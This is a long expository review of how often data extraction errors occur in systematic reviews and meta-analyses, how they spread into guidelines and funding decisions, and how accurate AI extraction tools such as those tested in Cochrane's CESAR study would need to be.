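The biggest study of human extraction, by Xu and colleagues, looked only at reviews of side effects and other harms. It covered 201 reviews of randomised trials published between 2015 and 2020, and included every meta-analysis in them that had at least five trials and showed the event counts. Four people checked the numbers for each trial against the article, its supplements, the trial registry and the manufacturer's website, and two of them then rechecked everything.

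| | Checked | With at least one number they could not reproduce | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 10,386 | 1,762 | 17.0% |
| Meta-analyses | 829 | 554 | 66.8% |
| Reviews | 201 | 171 | 85.1% |

The share rises from row to row because one bad entry is enough to count. If each trial has a 17% chance of a problem, a meta-analysis of five trials has a 61% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.83⁵).

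Xu and colleagues sorted the problems into five types. Three of the examples below appeared earlier, in the discussion of how errors affect a pooled result.

| Type | Share of the 1,762 | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 49.2% | Reviewers entered a wrong number, through a typing mistake, a miscalculation or the use of another outcome | 482 cases of heart failure instead of 68 |
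| Ambiguous | 29.9% | Nobody can tell where the number came from | 9 and 17 cases of heart failure, from a trial that reported only 14 heart problems of any kind |
| Zero assumption | 12.5% | The trial did not report the outcome, and reviewers assumed that there were no events | No severe infections in either group |
| Misidentification | 6.5% | Reviewers left out an eligible trial, included an ineligible one or counted one twice | Two articles on one trial of a cancer drug, entered as two trials |
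| Mismatching | 1.9% | Reviewers put correct numbers in the wrong groups | Groups of 55 and 53 people, entered as 53 and 55 |

Xu and colleagues call all of these data extraction errors, but some of the numbers they could not reproduce may be correct. An ambiguous number may be correct, since the reviewers may have combined several categories of side effect sensibly without explaining how. (Xu and colleagues did not count a mismatch if the reviewers said they had obtained the data from the trial's authors.) An assumed zero may also happen to be right. Misidentification, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, is strictly a mistake in choosing trials.

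Leaving out the ambiguous numbers lowers the share of affected trials from 17.0% to 11.9%. Counting only numerical and mismatching errors, where reviewers definitely entered the wrong thing, lowers it to 8.7%. This figure is the best to compare with a language model's rate of wrong values, though it could be slightly too low because Xu and colleagues could not obtain the original source for 3.1% of the trials and treated those as correct.

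The problems were more than twice as common for drugs (19.9% of trials) as for other treatments (8.9%), mostly surgery and devices. Xu and colleagues suggest that a surgical harm such as bleeding is easier to define than a drug harm such as liver toxicity. The extractors are not solely to blame, because trial reports often describe side effects using different terms and vague categories.

### What happened when Xu and colleagues corrected the data

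Xu and colleagues put the correct numbers into 288 meta-analyses and ran them again by the original methods.

| Change after correction | Meta-analyses | Share of 288 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect changed by 20% or more | 37 | 12.8% |
| Effect changed by 50% or more | 13 | 4.5% |
| Direction changed | 10 | 3.5% |
| Statistical significance changed | 19 | 6.6% |

Some of the changes were large. In one meta-analysis, the odds ratio, which compares the odds of an event instead of its risk, fell from 3.82 (1.27 to 11.45) to 0.93 (0.63 to 1.37), so an apparently large and statistically significant harm disappeared. The changes of direction may be less serious than they sound, because in both examples that Xu and colleagues print, the result was inconclusive before and after. One risk ratio went from 0.92 to 1.11, with an interval that included 1 each time.

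These are percentages of the 288 meta-analyses whose errors Xu and colleagues could all correct. Of the full 829, another 275 had no errors. The remaining 266 contained at least one ambiguous number, so nobody could work out the correct result.

So the 6.6% is how often significance changed among meta-analyses with errors that could be corrected. The risk is lower for a reader who doesn't know whether a meta-analysis of harms has errors. It is 2.3% (19 out of 829) if none of the 266 would have changed, and about 4.4% if they would have changed as often as the 288 did.

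It could be higher still, since the 266 may be worse than average. An untraceable number suggests poor reporting in the trial or poor record-keeping in the review, and either could cause other errors. Changes of 20% or more were also more common in meta-analyses with at least two types of error (28.2%) than in those with one (10.4%), and any of the 266 with a second type of error would be in the riskier group.

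### Do a second extractor and more experience help?

Of the reviews that Xu and colleagues checked, 83% said that two people had extracted the data. Reviews that reported double extraction or checking by another author had about the same odds of containing errors as the rest (odds ratio 0.9, 0.3 to 2.5). Experiments give better evidence, because this interval is too wide to rule out a large benefit and a review's methods section may not describe exactly what the team did.

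In 2006, Buscemi and colleagues compared double extraction with verification on 30 trials. *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the error rate in that study was 14.5% with double extraction and 17.7% with verification. Mathes and colleagues report that double extraction took 49 minutes longer on average. Neither method gave a pooled estimate significantly different from the reference standard in any of the six meta-analyses. A later trial by Li, Saldanha and colleagues found nearly equal error rates, 15% for double extraction and 16% for verification.

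Mathes and colleagues made an error when extracting data from the Buscemi study, even though one of them extracted the data and a second verified them. The study's error rates differ by 3.2 percentage points, a relative difference of about 22%. Mathes and colleagues give the right figure, 21.7%, but call it a "risk difference" in their text, which would mean 21.7 percentage points.

Experience seems to matter less than one might expect. In a 2010 study, Horton and colleagues grouped extractors by years of work on reviews and number of studies extracted, from 50 or fewer to more than 300. Mathes and colleagues report that median error rates were 24% to 26% at every level of overall experience. Less experienced extractors were generally slower, but their data did not produce significantly different pooled estimates.

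The largest experiment involved 100 postgraduate students at three centres in China. Zhu and colleagues described it first, and Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) published the final version under the same title. Each student extracted the four numbers needed for a 2×2 table from each of ten drug trials and ten trials of other treatments, in random order. Afterwards, 43 randomly formed pairs compared their answers and discussed any differences until they agreed.

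| | One student | After double-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Drug trials with an error | 64.7% | 44.9% |
| Other trials with an error | 59.9% | 39.5% |
| Wrong numbers, drug trials | 36.3% | 24.1% |
| Wrong numbers, other trials | 34.1% | 20.8% |

Double-checking removed about a third of the errors. All the students went through the same three stages, so this figure compares the same people before and after double-checking. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the articles again.

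After the students in each pair discussed their answers, a surprising 21% to 24% of the numbers were still wrong. If the two had made their mistakes independently, both would have been wrong on only 12% or 13%. Either the same passages misled both students or the pairs sometimes settled on the wrong answer. Both explanations are plausible, and either would limit how much a second person can reduce errors.

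Double-checking also worked better on some errors than others. Zhu and colleagues report that it cut the share of trials with numerical errors from 52% to 30%, but the share with numbers in the wrong groups went from 10% to 13%, a difference that could be due to chance. They suggest that the students focused on whether the numbers were right and overlooked which group they belonged to. This is worrying because swapping the groups can reverse a trial's result.

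Experienced teams would probably make far fewer errors than these students. Many of the students were still learning about reviews, and those with experience of meta-analysis made errors in 53% of trials, compared with 68% for those without. English was not their first language. Nothing depended on their answers, and they were paid about $22 for extracting data from ten articles, which took a median of about 80 minutes, or eight minutes each.

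The students can also be compared more directly with the original review teams. The articles came from meta-analyses in Xu and colleagues' database whose published data contained no errors, so the original teams had extracted every one of these trials correctly. This overstates the teams' skill, because Zhu and colleagues chose these meta-analyses for being error-free. Across the whole database, the teams' published data had problems in 17% of trials, compared with the 40% to 45% that remained after the students' double-checking.

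Zhu and colleagues chose postgraduates because, they say, students do much of the extraction for published reviews. So the experiment is still a reasonable guide to what happens when a team has one beginner extract the data and relies on another to catch the mistakes.

### Repeating whole reviews

Checking only the extracted data misses earlier errors, such as including the wrong trials. In *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) repeated several stages of ten reviews of health treatments published in November 2020. Two experienced reviewers, who had not seen the results, decided which studies were eligible, extracted the data and recalculated the first meta-analysis in each review.

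For eight of the ten results, the replicators' pooled estimate or the width of its confidence interval differed from the original by more than 10%. The replicators then looked at the original results, traced the differences and corrected their own mistakes, which reduced the number to five. One result had initially changed in statistical significance because the replicators misjudged whether one study was eligible. After the corrections, no result differed from the original in significance or direction.

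Both teams had extracted data from 40 of the study reports, and Hamilton and colleagues found 27 discrepancies. Only three were errors by the original reviewers, such as counting participants twice. Nine were trivial effects of the software, seven came from reading values off graphs, seven arose because the review had not explained how to choose among several results, and one had no clear explanation.

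This is encouraging, but the study was small and the reviews were unusually well reported. Only ten of an initial 300 gave enough detail to qualify. None of the ten meta-analyses had a changed conclusion, but the study's confidence interval for the true rate extends up to 28%. The result also depended on how the replicators handled difficult data. When they left out some figures reconstructed from survival curves in one meta-analysis and added a figure estimated from medians to another, one result lost significance and the other changed direction.

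An older study of the same kind was less reassuring. According to Hamilton and colleagues, Ford and colleagues (2010) repeated 16 meta-analyses from eight reviews of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome and found 80 extraction errors. Four of the 16 results (25%) changed in statistical significance. But the reviews had also missed 22 eligible trials and included 35 ineligible ones, so the extraction errors were only one possible cause of these changes.

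### Psychology and brain stimulation

Nearly all this evidence comes from medicine, much of it from drug trials. In psychology, Maassen and colleagues spent more than 500 hours trying to recalculate 500 individual study results from 33 meta-analyses.

They could reproduce 276 of the 500. Of the other 224, they classed 74 (15% of the total) as incorrect and another 96 (19%) as ambiguous, meaning that they could not tell what the original team had done. For the remaining 54 (11%), the original article did not contain enough information. As in Xu and colleagues' study, results that nobody could reproduce were much more common than results that were demonstrably wrong.

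Maassen and colleagues failed to reproduce 57% of the standardised mean differences but 33% of the correlations, which reviewers can often copy from the article. Figures that combined several results from one study were also harder to reproduce. In the meta-analyses, nine of the 33 pooled estimates changed slightly and none gained or lost significance, though the team's closest-match rule may have hidden some differences.

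Alsalti, Hussey and colleagues (2026), in *A Verification Report of Three Meta‐Analyses*, examined a narrower field, research on transcranial direct-current stimulation, which passes a weak electric current through the scalp. The three meta-analyses were about whether this helps people to learn or recover movements. They contained 47 study results, 37 of which had enough information to attempt a recalculation by the method the meta-analysis described. Seven of the 37 matched to two decimal places, nine more came within 0.05, and the other 21 did not match.

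In the three meta-analyses that Alsalti and colleagues checked, the pooled effects fell from 0.59 to 0.54, from 0.62 to 0.45 and from 0.66 to 0.42. The third effect was no longer significant, but it rested on only two of the original six studies. When they added results that they could match only by trial and error, the three figures became 0.70, 0.40 and 0.65, so only the second meta-analysis still had a clearly smaller effect. They found that all three had used data from outcomes other than those they named. They did not choose the meta-analyses systematically, so the study cannot give an error rate for the field, but it suggests that the problems in medicine and psychology also occur in other fields.

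### How often do errors overturn a conclusion?

Readers could conclude from the studies either that extraction errors are common but mostly harmless, or that they overturn enough results to matter.

| Study | What the researchers recalculated | Results that changed direction or significance |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Data in 34 Cochrane reviews | No conclusions affected, in their judgement |
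| Maassen and colleagues | 33 meta-analyses in psychology, using a sample of the studies in each | No change in significance |
| Hamilton and colleagues | 10 meta-analyses of health treatments | None, after corrections |
| Xu and colleagues | 288 meta-analyses of harms, all with errors | 3.5% in direction, 6.6% in significance |
| Tendal and colleagues | 10 meta-analyses, by ten people each | 14 of 100 |
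| Ford and colleagues | 16 meta-analyses of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome | 4 of 16 in significance |

The two highest figures are the weakest evidence about extraction errors. Ford and colleagues' figure includes the effect of choosing the wrong trials, and Tendal and colleagues' figure comes from people working alone, whose results differed mostly because they made different choices. Xu and colleagues' study is the largest and most relevant, and it supports an error rate of a few percent.

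But checking only for changes in direction or significance misses some errors that matter. A risk ratio can move from 1.3 to 1.9 and stay statistically significant, but a patient deciding whether to take the drug would want to know about the difference. In Xu and colleagues' study, nearly twice as many results changed by 20% or more as changed in significance.

The two readings lead to different advice. Mathes and colleagues, who take the first, argue that teams may not need to extract everything twice and could concentrate on the outcomes that determine the conclusion. Tang and colleagues, who found many errors left after double-checking, suggest that reviewers consider using three extractors. The evidence on how errors affect conclusions supports Mathes and colleagues, at least for reviews of benefits with many events and a clear result. A third extractor would add a lot of work and would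 mostly correct errors that don't change the conclusion.

The case for extra care is stronger for data on harms. Harmful events are often rare, so a miscount has a larger effect, and trial reports often describe side effects less clearly than benefits. Xu and colleagues point out that the earlier reassuring findings came largely from studies of outcomes measured on scales and may not apply to counts of side effects. Nobody has yet checked data on benefits and harms in the same reviews by the same method, so it is uncertain how much worse the problem is for harms.

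Even the reassuring figures may not apply to a language model with the same error rate. Human errors seem to raise estimates about as often as they lower them. When Xu and colleagues corrected the 288 meta-analyses, the estimated effect fell in 151 and rose in 137, and Maassen and colleagues found a similar balance in psychology. A model that made as many errors but repeated the same one across trials could overturn more conclusions than people do.

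## How does a wrong result reach treatment and policy?

A pooled estimate usually affects patients through a guideline or a decision about which treatments a health service will pay for. The people making these decisions first want to know how certain the estimate is. But the certainty rating depends partly on the same extracted numbers, so it exposes some extraction errors and hides others.

### How an error changes the certainty rating

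Cochrane reviews use a rating system called GRADE. According to *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews*, reviewers use it to rate the certainty of the evidence, and guideline panels use it to decide how strong a recommendation should be. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, while other evidence normally starts at low and can gain levels, for instance if the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

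Reviewers judge imprecision by asking whether the confidence interval includes results that would call for different decisions. *Efficacy of antimicrobial prophylaxis on the risk of surgical site infections*, a review of antibiotics in pet surgery, set thresholds for the absolute effect in advance and counted how many the interval crossed. Guideline panels sometimes help choose such thresholds, as one did for *Proactive therapeutic drug monitoring of biologic drugs*. *High-flow nasal oxygenation during gastrointestinal endoscopy* lists the signs of inconsistency as widely varying estimates, confidence intervals that barely overlap and a large I².

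In the invented review of exercise classes, swapping the groups in the smallest trial affects both judgements:

| | Correct data | Trial A's groups swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled risk ratio | 0.70 (0.53 to 0.92) | 0.81 (0.61 to 1.07) |
| People who fall, per 1,000 | 90 fewer (25 to 140 fewer) | 57 fewer (117 fewer to 21 more) |
| I² | 0% | 60% |

Suppose a panel thinks the classes are worthwhile if they keep at least 20 people in 1,000 from falling. With the correct data, the whole interval is beyond that threshold. With the swapped data, it runs from a large benefit to a small harm, and Trial A's result conflicts with those of the other two trials. The reviewers had already lowered the certainty of the evidence by one level for the small number of events and another for risk of bias. They could now lower it again, from low to very low, because of the wider interval or the inconsistency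 between trials.

In this case, the panel can at least see from the GRADE rating that it should not rely on the result. It gets no such warning when an error makes the evidence look better. In the earlier example of five trials that agreed, entering one standard error as a standard deviation narrowed the pooled interval until it excluded zero, and I² did not change. Reviewers would probably rate down the correct result for imprecision but not the wrong one, so the mistake would raise the certainty rating. None of GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating covers mistakes by the reviewers.

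A real meta-analysis of school programmes against obesity had elements of both problems. It reported that the programmes lowered children's body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height) by 0.39 points (0.30 to 0.47), with an I² of 86%. Ginell, Henschel and colleagues (2023), in *Unreliable Findings Due to Miscalculations and Errors*, traced most of the effect to one trial. The reviewers had entered a difference of −1.00 for this trial and given it 36% of the weight, so it supplied about 0.36 of the 0.39 points. Yet the trial's article had reported no significant effect and no measure of variation from which to calculate a weight. For another trial, the reviewers had apparently entered changes in weight in kilograms instead of BMI.

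Ginell and colleagues removed the first trial and corrected the second. The pooled reduction shrank to 0.04 points, with an interval from a reduction of 0.15 to an increase of 0.06, and I² fell to 54%. A panel using the published figures might have downgraded the evidence for inconsistency and still concluded that school programmes may reduce BMI. The corrected figures suggest the programmes make little or no difference.

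### From the rating to a recommendation

A guideline panel weighs a treatment's benefits against its harms, costs and burdens, and considers what patients want. It then makes either a strong recommendation, which most patients should follow, or a conditional one, which depends more on the patient. Low certainty in the evidence usually leads to a conditional recommendation. The exercise panel might conditionally recommend classes if it had the correct data, since they are cheap and fairly safe, but might make no recommendation if it had the swapped data.

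The panel may notice that Trial A disagrees with the others and ask the reviewers to check it. But disagreement between trials is often real. *Improving Rehabilitation Research to Optimize Care and Outcomes* reports that in a series of World Health Organization reviews of back pain, the reviewers lowered the certainty of the evidence in every review because the trials' results were inconsistent. An outlier caused by an extraction error would not look unusual in a field like that.

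Panels also compare treatments with one another, so an error can matter if it changes how the treatments rank. *Correcting calculation and data errors reveals that the original conclusions were incorrect* describes a meta-analysis that ranked drugs for weight loss. Correcting its errors changed the ranking substantially.

### From the estimate to a funding decision

Health technology assessment bodies advise health services on whether a treatment is worth its price. Many of them calculate its cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year of life in full health or the equivalent. The pooled estimate goes into this calculation as the size of the benefit:

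cost per QALY = (cost of treatment − savings) / QALYs gained

Suppose that exercise classes cost £180 per person, and that each person kept from falling saves £500 in care and gains 0.06 QALYs. These figures are invented too.

| Per 1,000 people | Correct data | Trial A's groups swapped |
|---|---|---|
| People kept from falling | 90 | 57 |
| Cost of classes | £180,000 | £180,000 |
| Savings | £45,000 | £28,500 |
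| QALYs gained | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Cost per QALY | £25,000 | £44,300 |

If the health service pays up to £30,000 per QALY, the error leads it to reject a treatment it would otherwise have funded. The error reduced the estimated benefit by 37% but raised the estimated cost per QALY by 77%, because the smaller benefit also reduced the savings.

The calculation uses the size of the effect whether or not it is statistically significant, so an error can reverse a funding decision without changing whether the effect is significant. Assessment bodies usually also test how the answer varies across the confidence interval, but this helps less if the error has made the interval too narrow.

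### What happens when trials are retracted

The best measurements of how bad data spread come from research on retracted trials, which journals have withdrawn because of fraud, error or other problems. The largest such study, VITALITY, was led by Chang Xu, who also led the 2022 check of reviews of harms. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) searched for every review that had cited any of 1,330 retracted trials and found 847 that had included at least one in a meta-analysis.

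They then tried to reproduce 4,095 meta-analyses from the published figures and succeeded with 3,902. They removed the retracted trials from each of these and repeated the analysis using the original method.

| Change after removing retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% (6.8% to 10.1%) |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% (14.2% to 17.9%) |
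| Both direction and significance | 3.9% (2.5% to 5.2%) |
| Size of the effect, by more than 50% | 15.7% (13.5% to 17.9%) |

Meta-analyses with fewer trials changed more often. An earlier study described in GPnotebook's *Retracted studies* was somewhat more reassuring, finding that significance changed in 18 of 173 meta-analyses, or about 10%. Cochrane's *Guidance document to accompany flowchart to determine significant impact* also cites research in which pooled estimates generally stayed similar.

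Xu and colleagues then traced the bad data into guidelines, starting with the 218 meta-analyses, from 68 reviews, whose conclusions had changed most. They found 157 guideline documents that used evidence from those reviews, including 89 formal guidelines and 42 consensus statements. They write that each review would contaminate at least three guidelines, but 157 documents divided by 68 reviews is only 2.3 per review. The average could be higher if some documents used several of the reviews.

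A guideline can cite a distorted review without using the distorted result. One of the 68 reviews compared two drugs for nausea after surgery. It found a risk ratio of 1.36 (1.05 to 1.77) across 19 trials, but removing the retracted trials left only three and changed the ratio to 0.94 (0.67 to 1.33). A 2014 American guideline cited the review but did not use this comparison. Xu and colleagues did not measure how many of the 157 documents would have given different advice without the retracted trials, so their count does not measure harm.

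VITALITY studied retracted trials, and its percentages show how sensitive meta-analyses are to the loss of a trial. An extractor who overlooks a trial's result changes the calculation in the same way, and omissions are a common error for language models. But the percentages don't estimate how often extraction errors change a result, because a fraudulent trial can be wrong in ways that a copying mistake is not, and removing a trial also discards any sound data in it.

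The reason for the retraction seems to have made little difference. Among meta-analyses affected by trials with data problems, 8.5% changed direction and 15.7% changed significance, almost the same as overall. The paper's percentages for trials retracted for other reasons were probably copied from the wrong analysis, because they and their confidence intervals are identical to those for outcomes measuring benefit.

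Fraudulent trials and extraction errors are more directly comparable at the step from review to guideline. A guideline panel cannot tell from a pooled estimate whether it is wrong because of a fraudulent trial or a typing mistake, so an extraction error could spread just as far. It may also last longer, because later reviewers can search for retraction notices, while an extraction error goes unnoticed until somebody rechecks the data.

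### A Cochrane review with its results reversed

In October 2004, Cochrane published a review of computer programs and websites that give information and support to people with chronic diseases. The review concluded that people who wanted the best clinical outcomes should not use them. *A Case Study of a Retracted Systematic Review* (Rada, 2005) describes the review's later retraction.

Ten days after publication, two scientists independently posted comments on the review. One wrote that the numbers appeared to be reversed in eight of the 11 studies. In a diabetes study, for example, a measure of blood sugar had fallen by 0.8 in the group using the program and by 0.1 in the control group. Lower is better, so this favoured the program, but the review had counted it against the program. The publisher announced a retraction on 6 December, blaming errors in data analysis.

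By then the advice had reached the public. University College London, where the lead reviewer worked, had issued a press release headed "Knowledge may be hazardous to web consumers' health", and *Time* had run the headline "Click to Get Sick?". Rada found 15 press reports in a news database, one of which covered the retraction. PubMed, the main index of medical research, did not mark the review as retracted until March 2005.

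Some patients in online groups rejected the finding because it contradicted their own experience. Others accepted it but thought they could tell good information from bad. Rada studied press coverage and patients' reactions, not their health, and there is no documented case of the advice harming a patient. The review was retracted less than two months after publication, so a guideline panel would have had little time to use it.

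### Missing minus signs in a climate report

An environmental case went further into policymaking. In 2009 the economist Richard Tol combined 14 estimates of how global warming would affect the world economy, and found that warming of up to about 2°C could bring a net benefit. In *Correction and Update* (Tol, 2014), he acknowledged that the paper's table had omitted the minus signs from two of the estimates, turning losses into gains. One of the two estimates was also wrong in the analysis.

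Tol had used the same collection of estimates in later papers. One of these became the basis for part of a draft report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. The draft stated that moderate climate change "may be beneficial". Bob Ward, who reported the errors and described the dispute for the LSE, points out that Tol was also a lead author of the IPCC chapter.

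In October 2014 the IPCC (2015) replaced that statement and wrote that 17 of the 20 estimates were negative. It made the correction before the final report, and nobody has documented a policy decision that depended on the mistake.

The missing signs were only part of the reason for the wrong conclusion. There were also so few estimates that the result depended heavily on one that showed a large gain. Ward, a critic of Tol, reports that the curve still showed a benefit up to about 2°C after Tol corrected the signs and added two estimates. The benefit disappeared when Tol added five more estimates from newer work.

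Corrections can also introduce errors. Tol's first correction contained further mistakes, and Retraction Watch's *Second correx for controversial paper on the financial benefits of climate change* reports that the journal had to publish a second correction. While fixing its chapter, the IPCC changed two estimated losses from 1.8% and 4.6% of income to 2.1% and 6.1%. The IPCC's *Errata in the Working Group II contribution* (2018) changed them back.

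### What limits the damage, and what spreads it

An error does less damage when other researchers have answered the same question independently. Around the time of the 2004 Cochrane review, another meta-analysis found that web-based health programmes helped people gain knowledge and change their behaviour, so a careful reader could have seen that the two disagreed. But this protection depends on each team extracting its own data. Later papers that reuse a table, as Tol's did, repeat its errors and seem to confirm them.

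Panels can question a review before they use it, but they sometimes use it before those questions are resolved. In 2011 the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists warned that babies born at home were two to three times as likely to die in their first month as those born in hospital. According to NEJM Clinician, the college's statement relied mainly on one meta-analysis. Critics had already attacked it, and *Home-birth Study Investigated* (Check Hayden, 2011) reports that the journal that published it was investigating but had not told the college.

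In *Planned home vs hospital birth*, Michal, Janssen and colleagues (2011) found many numerical errors in the study and reported that nearly two thirds of its calculations had used a faulty online calculator. When the journal's investigators recalculated three outcomes, they found slight differences but no major changes, and they did not recommend retraction. It is also not clear that extraction was the main problem. One expert thought it mattered far more that the analysis of newborn deaths had left out a Dutch study of over 300,000 home births.

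Authors can correct a review when they update it, but only if they know something is wrong. In VITALITY, 38% of the affected reviews were published after at least one of their trials had been retracted, and most of the reviews had not been corrected. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that journals take a median of 22 months to publish a first correction after receiving a concern about a trial.

Errors in extraction or calculation may not lead to a formal retraction. Cochrane withdrew a review of zinc for colds after several complaints, including one about how its authors had derived means and standard deviations. Retraction Watch's *JAMA article on zinc for the common cold retracted* (2016) reports that the final notice gave a different reason, unexplained similarities to the data in another review. Harri Hemilä, who wrote that other review, commented that "sloppiness is rarely a reason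 for retractions".

Faster reviewing could help teams correct errors sooner. A medical review typically takes 10 to 14 months, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*, and AI tools might let teams update their reviews as new studies appear. But an update would remove an old extraction error only if the team extracted data from the old studies again, instead of just adding new rows to the existing table.

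## How accurate does extraction have to be?

The main standards for systematic reviews don't set a maximum error rate for extracted data. *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* (Flemyng, 2026) reports that there is no agreed figure for AI tools either. Three tests seem reasonable, though a model can pass one and fail another. A model could be acceptable if it makes no more errors than people do, if its error rate stays below a fixed limit, or if its errors leave the review's conclusion unchanged.

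### Standards that prescribe a procedure

Cochrane requires double extraction for outcome numbers. Similarly, the US Institute of Medicine's standard, quoted by Mathes and colleagues, is that teams should "use two or more researchers, working independently" for numerical and other critical data. Neither standard sets a required level of accuracy, so two researchers could comply and still get a quarter of the numbers wrong.

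It makes sense to write the rule this way because nobody has the correct answers during a real review, so nobody can measure the error rate, but anyone can check whether two people did the work. But the rule doesn't help a team decide whether a model can replace one of those people, and Mathes and colleagues judged the evidence behind such standards weak. The American standards are now being revised, and one webinar in the series on updating them was about AI tools (the National Academies' *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow*, 2026).

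*Performance Metrics for AI in SLRs* (systematic literature reviews) reports that the bodies advising health services on funding give no numerical thresholds for AI in screening, the stage at which reviewers choose which studies to include. But these bodies increasingly agree that sensitivity must be very high.

Cochrane lets authors use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour of the review. Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy, explains that when a tool is based on a language model, either people verify its output or the team tests it within its own review. A team that chooses the test needs a pass mark, which Flemyng advises setting in advance.

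### No worse than people

Drug researchers often ask whether a new treatment is non-inferior to the old one, meaning not worse by more than a margin they chose beforehand. The same standard suits extraction. Guidelines already depend on data that people extracted, so a method with the same faults would leave patients no worse off. If it were also faster, reviews would be more up to date.

It is hard to decide which people to compare a model with, because their error rates differ. Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026), in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, put the share of extracted data items with errors at around 15%, with most of the errors minor. The rate was higher for the pairs of students in Zhu and colleagues' experiment and lower in the published reviews that Xu and colleagues checked. Covidence, which sells review software, also says in *How we evaluate AI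 models for evidence synthesis* that a reference point for extraction is not straightforward to define. The fairest comparison is probably with whoever the model would replace, which may be a pair of experienced reviewers or a single student.

A model may repeat the same error in every trial, so one that gets 10% of numbers wrong could distort a pooled estimate more than people who get 15% wrong. A comparison between models and people therefore has to cover the direction of the errors and whether they recur, as well as how many there are.

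### A fixed limit on errors

A fixed limit avoids the question of which people to compare the model with, but somebody has to choose the limit. An error budget for a typical meta-analysis can show what a given limit means. Ten trials with four numbers each (events and people in each of two groups) make 40 numbers. If each is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are right is p⁴⁰.

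| Accuracy | Wrong numbers expected among 40 | Chance that all 40 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 3.6 | 2% |
| 98% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 99.5% | 0.2 | 82% |

At 91% accuracy, the table will almost certainly contain an error. For a 95% chance of a table with no errors, accuracy would have to be about 99.87%, or one error in every 780 numbers. Human extractors did not come close to that in any study described so far.

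Real errors are not independent. An extractor who misreads a results table may get all four numbers for that trial wrong, and a model that misunderstands an instruction may get the whole review wrong. Here is what an accuracy of 91% would mean in each case:

| How the errors occur | Chance that all 40 are right | What is wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| One number at a time | 2% | Usually a few scattered numbers |
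| One whole trial at a time | 39% | One or two trials, usually |
| The whole table at once | 91% | Everything |

The last row has by far the best chance of a perfect table, but the worst outcome when errors occur. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the errors are grouped.

The budget also becomes too strict as reviews grow. With 100 trials and 400 numbers, even 99.5% accuracy gives only a 13% chance of a perfect table, but a single wrong result usually matters much less among 100 trials than among ten. A separate limit on major errors is more useful than a limit on all errors, though deciding which errors are major is subjective.

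### No change in the conclusion

Users of a review care most about whether its conclusion is right. In a 2025 Cochrane survey, people with an interest in evidence synthesis and AI supported using AI as long as no errors affected a review's findings or conclusions (Flemyng 2025, *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*).

Checking whether errors changed a review's conclusions is the most relevant test of accuracy, but also the hardest to apply. It requires the correct data, and a team that already had those would not need the model. Researchers can test this experimentally by extracting the data for the same review in two ways and comparing the results. But changed conclusions are fairly rare, so the experiment has to be large. If 15 meta-analyses all kept their conclusions, the true rate of changes could still be about 20%. Showing that the rate was below 2% would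 take nearly 200 meta-analyses with no changes.

The result would also depend on which reviews the researchers picked. A careless extractor could do well on reviews with large effects and many trials, then fail on one whose confidence interval ends at 0.98. The researchers would have to define "conclusion" too, since a change in effect size alone can reverse a funding decision, as it did for the exercise classes.

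### CESAR

Cochrane is running a study, CESAR, the Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods, that uses elements of all three tests. It compares human-only, AI-assisted and fully automated work in updates of real Cochrane reviews. Tahmasebi and colleagues, who are on the study team, explain why they wanted it by citing a 2022 survey of 253 reviewers, technology assessors and guideline developers. In that survey, 89% had used an automation tool, but the biggest barrier to using one was not knowing how well it worked.

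Late in 2025 Cochrane invited developers to propose tools and received 48 submissions. Cochrane reports that staff first looked for tools that covered screening or extraction, were already available, had undergone some evaluation and would be affordable. They then scored the 18 that passed, giving double weight to the quality of the evaluations and to agreement with RAISE, a set of recommendations on the responsible use of AI in reviews. Seven volunteer advisers considered the nine tools with the highest scores, dropped two for lack of public evaluation studies and ranked the rest. The top two, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, entered the study, and the other five are in reserve.

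Cochrane had hoped to favour open-source software, but only one of the final seven tools was open source, and it could not extract data. Cochrane also excluded tools that carry out several tasks without human oversight. CESAR will therefore provide little evidence about autonomous agents, which have become much more capable since the selection began.

Cochrane chose the tools based on what developers submitted, without trying them in real reviews. Some of the published evidence also comes from developers. Kallmes, Thurnham and colleagues report validations of Nested Knowledge's software in *Human‐in‐the‐Loop Artificial Intelligence System for Systematic Literature Review*, and Kevin Kallmes is the company's chief executive. Gartlehner, who leads CESAR, discloses another connection to the company in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*. Gartlehner has a post at RTI International,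 a research institute that bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024, but has no personal financial interest in either tool.

CESAR's design comes from the adaptive platform trials that tested COVID-19 treatments. Such a trial compares several treatments with one shared control group, drops those that do badly and adds new ones without starting again. In CESAR, the treatments are AI tools and the control is Cochrane's usual method, in which two people do the work. This design suits a field where a tool can be out of date before a conventional study of it is published.

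Gartlehner's plan was for 10 to 15 review updates, which the researchers would choose for convenience and assign to the tools at random. The teams screen abstracts, screen full articles and extract data, and the researchers measure:

- sensitivity and precision, along with the F1 score, which combines the two
- how much the sensitivity of a fully automated task varies over ten runs on the same day
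- the total time from starting a task to having verified output
- how easy reviewers find the tool to use
- the share of errors that are major, moderate or inconsequential, and what the errors do to the meta-analyses and certainty ratings

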